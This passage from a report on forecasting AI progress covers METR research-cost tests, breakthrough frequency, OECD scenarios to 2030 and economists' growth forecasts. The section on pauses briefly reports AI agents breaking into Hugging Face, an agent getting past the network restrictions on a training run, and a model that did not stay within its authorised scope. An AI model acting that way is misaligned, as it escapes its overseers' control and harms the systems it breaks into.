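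METR also compared AI with people on cost. Volunteers have spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on the volunteers' work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and these models are no longer the newest, but the test measures useful research output, unlike lines of code or staff opinions.

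All the evidence about Anthropic comes with conflicts of interest. The company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, when rapid progress would attract investors, but its safety policy gave it a reason to report less acceleration. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. AI probably already speeds up research noticeably at one leading company, but by much less than the tenfold gains in *AI 2027*.

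### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run, and OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

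Short pauses delay progress without changing its rate. If horizons double every four months, a two-week halt leaves them about 8% shorter at any later date than they would have been without it, and a two-month halt leaves them 29% shorter. The actual loss may be smaller, since researchers can keep working on algorithms while training stops. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, but METR, in an assessment that covered much of the same period, still found Anthropic's models improving twice as fast as before.

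Larger reductions would probably need companies to act together, because one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. By METR's estimate, Amodei's own company was accelerating at the time. A forecast of AI progress therefore has to include a guess about politics. For example, a limit on new data centres could reduce growth in compute for years.

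### Telling acceleration from steady progress

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Completing such projects would be an important milestone but not evidence of acceleration, because a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches three working weeks in about a year. To detect a change of pace, governments need to repeat the same measurements and check whether the time between gains is changing.

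The table gives rough guides for a year of observations.

| What to measure | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Epoch score from any company | rises by more than 20 points | rises by about 15 points | rises by fewer than 10 points |
| Horizon on long tasks that people have actually timed | each doubling is shorter than the last | doubles about every four months | each doubling is longer than the last |
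| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | go from none to many | become occasional | remain absent |
| Research budget at which AI is still cheaper than people | grows by a larger factor with each generation | grows by a similar factor each time | stops growing |

If the measures in the first two rows sped up while those in the last two barely moved, AI would be getting better at checkable work without yet taking over the judgement that research needs. If all four sped up while compute grew at its usual rate, the feedback loop would be the most likely cause.

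A slowdown is easier to misread because it can have several causes. If companies paused voluntarily, test scores should later return to their old rate of growth, or briefly exceed it as companies release the models they held back. If power or money has run short, growth in compute will slow before growth in scores does. If current methods are reaching their limits, scores will flatten even though compute keeps growing. To tell these causes apart, governments would need figures on compute and unreleased models as well as public test scores.

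## Whether breakthroughs can be foreseen

Forecasters might be able to tell from compute figures and test scores that current methods are reaching their limits, but not when somebody will find a better one. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict future discoveries and that, because discoveries shape the course of history, nobody can predict that either. His claim about discoveries is close to a point of logic, since anyone who could set out today exactly what a researcher will find in 2035 would already have made the discovery.

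Popper's objection is sound against any forecast that describes the next breakthrough in detail, but we can still estimate how often breakthroughs come and what effects one would have. An insurer can't tell which houses in a city will burn down next year but can predict roughly how many will. A health minister can work out what would happen to hospital staffing if AI learned on the job as well as a junior doctor, without knowing how to build such an AI. Popper accepted predictions of what would follow under stated conditions, and projections are predictions of this kind.

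Insurers can estimate how often fires occur because they have records of thousands of them. AI has had only a handful of breakthroughs, so forecasters have to draw on the history of other technologies to estimate how often breakthroughs occur.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the strength of chess programs. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

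Ten events produced jumps of more than a century's worth of progress that also broke clearly with the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. Nearly a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and on average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

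Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress at once. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. A breakthrough can change a field without producing a visible jump in the scores.

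A sudden jump in a technology may be followed by faster progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), an update by Katja Grace, found that 15 of 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the printing press, for example, the time that book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a government that saw AI leap ahead should expect more fast progress.

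Some sudden jumps came from gradual advances. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, when they were already about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. The speed record for the crossing jumped by some 350 years' worth of progress in a day. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile can't coast across an ocean unless it starts out extremely fast, and rocket speeds were rising more quickly than aircraft speeds, so Grace thinks an attentive observer could have foreseen that jump. AI agents may have a similar threshold. An agent that needs rescuing on every second job needs constant supervision, while one that needs rescuing on every thousandth can work alone. Gradual gains in reliability could therefore suddenly change how firms use AI, and anyone tracking reliability would see the change coming.

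Trends can also point to jumps that never happen. The size of British warships grew along a hyperbolic curve, the kind some people expect from automated AI research, and the curve implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Around that time the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

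### Discoveries that experts missed

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, which was surprising because physicists didn't expect a ceramic to superconduct. A related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The theory had described the known materials well, but physicists had wrongly assumed that the temperature limit for those materials applied to all others.

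Leading experts have also underestimated how soon breakthroughs in their own fields would come. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and had built a bomb by 1945. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016.

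These stories are memorable because the experts were wrong, and people rarely collect cases where experts were right. In 1989, most physicists doubted two chemists' claim to have achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and the physicists were right. So an expert's prediction that a breakthrough is decades away is still some evidence. It is weakest when it rests on the limits of existing methods, as it did with superconductors, and much of the case that AI will stop short of human ability rests on such limits.

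### Many small gains or a few large ones

If AI has improved through thousands of small refinements, its progress should be fairly predictable, because no single discovery matters much. If most of the improvement came from a few large ideas, progress over the next decade depends on whether somebody has another. Researchers disagree about which is true, partly because they count advances in different ways.

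*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's older review of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware and that improvements tended to be incremental. Genewein and colleagues take a similar view of modern AI.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in modern AI come from statistics on finished models. Researchers compare how much compute each model used with how well it performed, then attribute any improvement not explained by compute to better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues did this for hundreds of language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This method estimates the total gain but can't identify which ideas produced it.

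In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that total by measuring individual improvements. They took a small modern transformer, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because their effects partly overlapped.

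Researchers compared designs at several sizes, including the transformer and the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach the easier of two error targets and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gave a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early transformer. A discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on multiplied that gain by 3.7. Everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

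These figures depend on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs with roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data, which may account for some of the 6.5-fold difference between their total and Ho's.

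In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it only about 15 times more efficient, well short of the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

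The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, so they couldn't have detected its effect. They also point out that small models benefit more from clean text because they have little capacity to spare for bad text, and that many design changes were valuable because they kept huge training runs from breaking down. Their result still matters for forecasts. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web scrape, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. But choosing data is the kind of research that AI could do by trial and error.

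Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives weight to both explanations but finds that neither fully accounts for the pace. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Agreement between estimates can be misleading because they may measure different kinds of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all suggest efficiency doubles every six to eight months, and notes that two are for training a model and the third is for running one.

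A smooth trend is poor evidence that breakthroughs don't matter. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and companies increase compute every year, measured efficiency will rise steadily for years after a single discovery. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

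This also affects the research feedback loop. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the compute used to train it. Suppose a company has an A of 80 and a T of 100, so C is 8,000. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000, C rises only to 10,000, because the company lacks the chips to exploit the better algorithms. But the same appendix suggests another reading, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If the chips ran short, they might look for different ideas. The appendix treats the link between efficiency and scale as conclusively shown, which seems too strong for a result that rests on such small models.

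If the link is real, people may fail to recognise a breakthrough even after publication, and one as important as the transformer might already be in a paper that few people have read. An idea that will bring a several-hundredfold gain at full scale can look like a modest refinement in a small-scale test, or even make a small model worse.

### How long the wait could be

Even if people knew how often to expect a breakthrough, its date would still be uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs one breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that it hasn't already come. The chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − 0.9^t, which reaches 10% after one year, 50% after 6.6 years and 90% after nearly 22 years.

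Suppose AGI needs three breakthroughs, each with an independent 10% chance of being made in any year that researchers look for it. If researchers look for all three at once, the chance of having all of them after t years is (1 − 0.9^t)³. If each breakthrough depends on the one before, the wait is longer.

| What AGI needs | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
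| One breakthrough | 1 year | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| Three, sought in parallel | 6 years | 15 years | 32 years |
| Three, each depending on the last | 10 years | 25 years | 51 years |
| Three in parallel, with AI tripling the rate | 2 years | 5 years | 11 years |

With these assumptions, a forecaster would be wrong to give a range narrower than 1 to 22 years for a single breakthrough, though a range that wide might sound evasive. A breakthrough would also never be overdue. After ten years without one, the median remaining wait would still be 6.6 years if the yearly chance really was 10%.

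Nobody knows the yearly chance of a breakthrough. If 3% and 30% seemed equally likely, there would be an 80% chance of the wait lasting between about seven months and 53 years. Ten years without a breakthrough would raise the probability of the 3% figure being correct from 50% to 96%.

AI's own history gives only a rough idea of how often breakthroughs happen. A generous list since 2012 might include AlexNet, the transformer and the models that reason at length. By a standard statistical test, three breakthroughs in 15 years are compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every 20 months to one every 24 years. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) write that it may be reasonable to expect further innovations on the transformer's scale within five years. A 50% chance of one in that time works out to about 13%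 a year. That is the chance of any breakthrough on that scale, which may not be the one AGI needs.

The last row of the table shows why the pace of AI and the arrival of breakthroughs can't be forecast separately. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the median wait for three breakthroughs falls from 15 years to five, and each discovery might speed up the search for the others. If AI improves slowly, researchers get less help and the wait stays long. Treating pace and breakthroughs as independent would make both very early and very late dates look less likely than they are. AI may also help with some breakthroughs more than others. If it tripled the rate for two but did nothing for the third, perhaps because testing that one took months of work with real robots, the median would be about eight years.

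### What experts expect next

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts from four continents, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The experts expected the fastest progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined reasoning, in agents that do longer tasks on a computer, in specialist knowledge, and in systems that combine text, images and sensor data. The first expectation has held up well. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has since generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

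They expected slower progress with robots, original ideas, long-range planning and work that involves many people or has no clear right answer. They agreed that memory and learning were serious weaknesses, but were divided and unsure about whether extending current methods would be enough. They also disagreed about whether AI could learn how the physical world works from more video and sensor data or would need a new design that could represent cause and effect.

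Nine people are too few to represent the field, and they had little confidence in their own dates. Their answers are more useful as a list of discoveries to ask about, each with consequences that people can work out in advance.

### Four classes of progress to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe four broad ways AI could develop by 2030 and score each on nine OECD indicators. The scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

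| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring its own thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
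| Acting independently as a robot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the AI of 2030 is much like that of 2025, although firms keep finding new uses for it. If progress slows, AI does well-specified jobs that would take a person hours or days, while people still define the work and check important decisions. If progress continues, AI completes many month-long professional projects on a computer, with people setting the goals and limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or beats people at almost all cognitive work, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

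Breakthroughs play a different part in each class. Progress could continue through either refinements or new discoveries. Acceleration combines larger training runs, new discoveries and growing help from AI itself. A stall could come from technical limits that no discovery overcomes, a collapse in investment or government policy.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. The levels their experts expected fell between the slowing and continuing classes, but all the experts thought a wide range was plausible. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and in its stalled class, AI in 2030 completes four-hour software tasks half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month the paper came out, could already complete tasks about three times as long at that success rate. A stall that began now would therefore leave AI more capable than the paper's stalled class describes.

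Each class has a historical parallel. Airliner speeds stalled around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed, computer chips improved steadily, and DNA sequencing accelerated. These parallels show that all four patterns occur, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow. Engineers knew that airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but nobody has found an equivalent barrier for AI.

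In the four classes, different abilities are assumed to keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. A breakthrough in one area, or the lack of one, would change those rates, so the paper adds two variants to each class.

| Variant | Class | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | AI gets better at problems such as coding and mathematics but can't link tasks into a larger job |
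| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | AI checks its own work well enough to do simple computer jobs alone |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Robots cope with clutter, bad weather and changing light |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | AI remains poor at dealing with groups and remembering people |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | AI can't retain what it learns at work |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision and physical skills stay at their 2024 level |
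| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Physical skills also reach human level |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | AI exceeds human level at everything except physical skills, which match it |

The paper's AGI variant is stricter than the economic definition of AGI. In the main accelerating class, AI would already meet the economic definition before robots caught up.

Forgetful AI shows how much could depend on memory. It scores one point lower than the main class on knowledge, learning and memory, and also on problem solving and social interaction, because both rely on remembering what happened before. Experienced staff would stay valuable for what they remember, as in a world without further breakthroughs, but a breakthrough in memory could quickly remove that advantage.

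The Digital-Only AI and Simple Robots scenarios separate the pace of progress from its direction. In the first, AI advances quickly but robots barely improve, so office workers face far more competition from machines than cleaners or builders do. In the second, AI advances more slowly overall but scores higher on physical skills, and robots can do simple jobs in places that nobody has specially arranged for them. A government that expected slow progress to protect manual work might retrain redundant clerks as cleaners and farm workers, just as robots became able to do parts of those jobs.

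## How much the economy would change

Economists who assume the same AI capabilities can disagree tenfold about how fast the economy would grow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year. An economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth and in under three years at 30%.

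Some of the lowest estimates don't assume AGI. Karger and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It covers the tasks that firms could realistically hand to AI soon, so it has little bearing on AGI. People who assume AGI, or something close to it, differ mostly because they disagree about how much the tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy, and for how long.

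### When output can buy more workers

For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people came up with more ways to grow food. This feedback loop sped up growth over the centuries, but it broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. A modern economy can quickly turn extra output into machines, but not into workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI would restore the loop, because a firm that wanted another worker could buy more chips.

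Their first argument uses a standard growth equation:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that investment can add to. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Investment in research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by only 2^0.32. Growth keeps accelerating if β + 0.32 is more than 1. Today K consists of machines and buildings, and β is about 0.4, so the sum is about 0.72, well below 1. If K also included AI workers that could do everything people do, β would be close to 1. Doubling investment in everything would then multiply output by about 2.5, which would pay for an even larger round of investment.

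The second argument needs no new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if

c < $150,000 × q^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and q is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put c at about $15,000, assuming that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Society would then need to save 20% of its output, which many Western countries have done. If c were $50,000, it would need to save 46%. The estimate covers chips and electricity but not a body, so it is too low for an AI plumber.

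Third, they argue that fast automation could bring a short burst of growth even if it then stopped. If automation raised output tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century. They examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for things made by people. They say many of these objections don't specify how much slower growth would be. A shortage of energy, for example, might limit growth to 10% a year or only to 100%. They also admit that they are applying their own models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

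Epoch AI, where both of them worked, has since built *GATE* (2025), a simulation of this process that anyone can run online. In the simulation, society invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. The extra output pays for another round of investment. Users can change the assumptions, such as how well AI work can replace human work, how slowly factories can expand, and how much the economy depends on things in fixed supply, such as land.

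GATE's standard settings favour fast investment because they assume a benevolent planner who knows how AI will develop and makes every decision for everyone's long-term benefit. An optional setting accounts for real investors' uncertainty about whether the next data centre will pay off. The model also treats all labour as one range of tasks, without separating manual from mental work. It therefore can't represent an economy in which AI does the office jobs while people still do the plumbing, as may well happen in the first years of AGI.

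### The slowest task sets the limit

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because they limit the output of everything that depends on them.

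How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another at all, just as extra wheels can't make up for a missing engine. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one kind of work would make total output unlimited. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3 and tests values from 0.1 to 0.5.

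The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5. With two kinds of work, A and B, output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/A + b/B

where a and b are fixed weights. This works like a journey in two legs, where the total time is the sum of the time each leg takes. Suppose that a/A makes up a share s of the total. In a competitive market, s is also the share of spending that goes on A. If AI makes A unlimited and free, a/A falls to zero, and the rest of the sum is (1 − s)/Y. The new level of output is therefore Y/(1 − s), or 1/(1 − s) times as much as before. Making half the work free doubles output, and making 90% of it free multiplies output by ten. For any σ below 1, the multiple is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

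Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all software work free and unlimited, total output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for roughly a third of the economy. Making all of it unlimited would raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 20% at 0.3.

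These results seem far too small, partly because the calculation holds everything else constant. If AI did all the cognitive work, about half of the labour that employers now pay for would be available for other jobs, but the formula leaves out anything useful that labour would produce.

### If people or robots take on the remaining work

Suppose instead that people do all the work at first, that they are equally good at every task, and that workers who lose a task to AI move to the remaining ones. If AI takes half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. Output then doubles a second time, to four times its original level. If AI takes 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold. In general, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). The table gives the total gain and, in brackets, how much it would add to yearly growth if spread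 over 20 years.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Elasticity | Remaining work stays the same | Freed workers move to remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times (3.5%) | 4 times (7%) |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times (12%) | 100 times (26%) |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times (1.5%) | 2.7 times (5%) |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times (5%) | 27 times (18%) |

With the same AI doing 90% of tasks, growth could be anywhere from 5% to 26% a year, depending on the elasticity and on what happens to displaced workers. GATE lets users choose between the same two extremes, in which these workers either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. The reality must be between the two, because a redundant clerk could learn to look after elderly people within months but would need many years to become a surgeon, and the remaining jobs may be in a different city.

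If robots took over the remaining tasks, there would be no weak links left, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could produce more machines. Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy give a starting point. Machines and buildings are worth about 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of them corresponds to 40 cents of output a year. Society invests 20% of that output, or 8 cents, while 5 cents' worth of machines and buildings wears out, so the stock grows by 3% a year. For it to grow by 30% at the same rates of saving and wear, each dollar of machines and buildings would have to produce $1.75 a year.

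Full automation therefore wouldn't guarantee explosive growth, which would also require machine workers that cost very little relative to what they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 worker would probably be cheap enough, but a $300,000 robot that did one builder's job wouldn't be.

### How soon the weak links would go

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate from history how quickly machines take over tasks. They find that since 1950, machine productivity in the US private sector has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people doing tasks by hand. A firm usually replaces a person with a machine when the two cost about the same, so it gains little at first and more later as the machine improves. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even though the machines it already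 had would have kept improving.

These estimates depend on how many tasks firms automated each year, which nobody recorded. Jones and Tonetti got their figures from ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people could have been as small as 0.1 points a year.

They then project two futures. If AI continues the private sector's overall pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited output of everything else would make the economy about 3.6 times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth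 would then slow to the rate at which people got better at those last tasks, such as calming a confused patient or running a kindergarten class.

Jones and Tonetti's work is a draft, and its headline results have changed. The abstract of the January version reported only that accelerating growth would make output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060, but by March the explosion in 2060 was among the main findings. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the cautious conclusion from Jones's essay. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones imagines.

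Economists' and AI optimists' models both predict explosive growth once machines can do everything, and slow growth while some essential task still needs people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to such tasks, known as weak links. Past automation is a poor guide to how long weak links would last if AGI learned new tasks as quickly as people do.

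### What economists and others forecast

Karger and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what different groups expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Most of the results combine the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

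Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people can:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
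- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can shrink years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress a 39%, 47% and 14% chance. Superforecasters gave 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public gave 41%, 41% and 18%. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as economists did. When the survey closed, AI was already completing half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, so the description of slow progress may have been out of date for programming, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs.

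Respondents then forecast the US economy twice, first as they expected it to be and then assuming rapid progress. Each cell in the table gives the two median forecasts in that order.

| Forecast (expected / if progress is rapid) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
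| Adults in work or looking for it, 2030 | 61% / 59% | 61% / 60% | 62% / 59% | 62% / 61% |
| Adults in work or looking for it, 2050 | 58% / 55% | 60% / 54% | 58% / 55% | 60% / 58% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2% / 75% | 72.9% / 75% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 72% / 75% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% / 80% | 75% / 80% | 74.5% / 75% | 75% / 80% |

For comparison, economic growth recently averaged 2.4%, about 62.6% of adults were in work or looking for it at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023. Most economists thought that AI would probably improve a great deal by 2030 but that economic trends would hardly change. They expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as they had adopted electricity and computers. They also pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

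Even under rapid progress, no group's median came near 30%. Growth of 3.5% would be slower than the 4.1% a year that the US averaged from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939. But the economists were much less certain in this case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, gives their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s as 1% to 7%. The range for the share of adults in the labour force was 45.5% to 61%, and the lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving work.

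Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI under rapid progress. This figure is the difference between economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress, equal to 4.2% of adults. "Lost jobs" may overstate the harm, because some of those people might choose to stop working after becoming richer. Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, while AI experts expected 8%.

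Under rapid AI progress, economists' median forecast was that the typical household's income would rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, after adjusting for inflation. They still expected workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45%, and AI experts expected it to fall to 40%.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

An economist who forecasts 2% growth and one who forecasts 4% might disagree about how good AI will get, or about what good AI does to an economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the total spread in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the results were:

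- 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress;
- 16% came from economists disagreeing about growth at a given level of AI progress;
- 5% came from each economist's own uncertainty about how far AI would progress;
- 0.3% came from economists disagreeing about how far AI would progress.

Disagreement about AI's effects was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the gap was even wider, at 40% for effects against 0.2% for progress. An earlier essay by Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about AI's progress. The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the US public also pointed toward Cunningham's conclusion.

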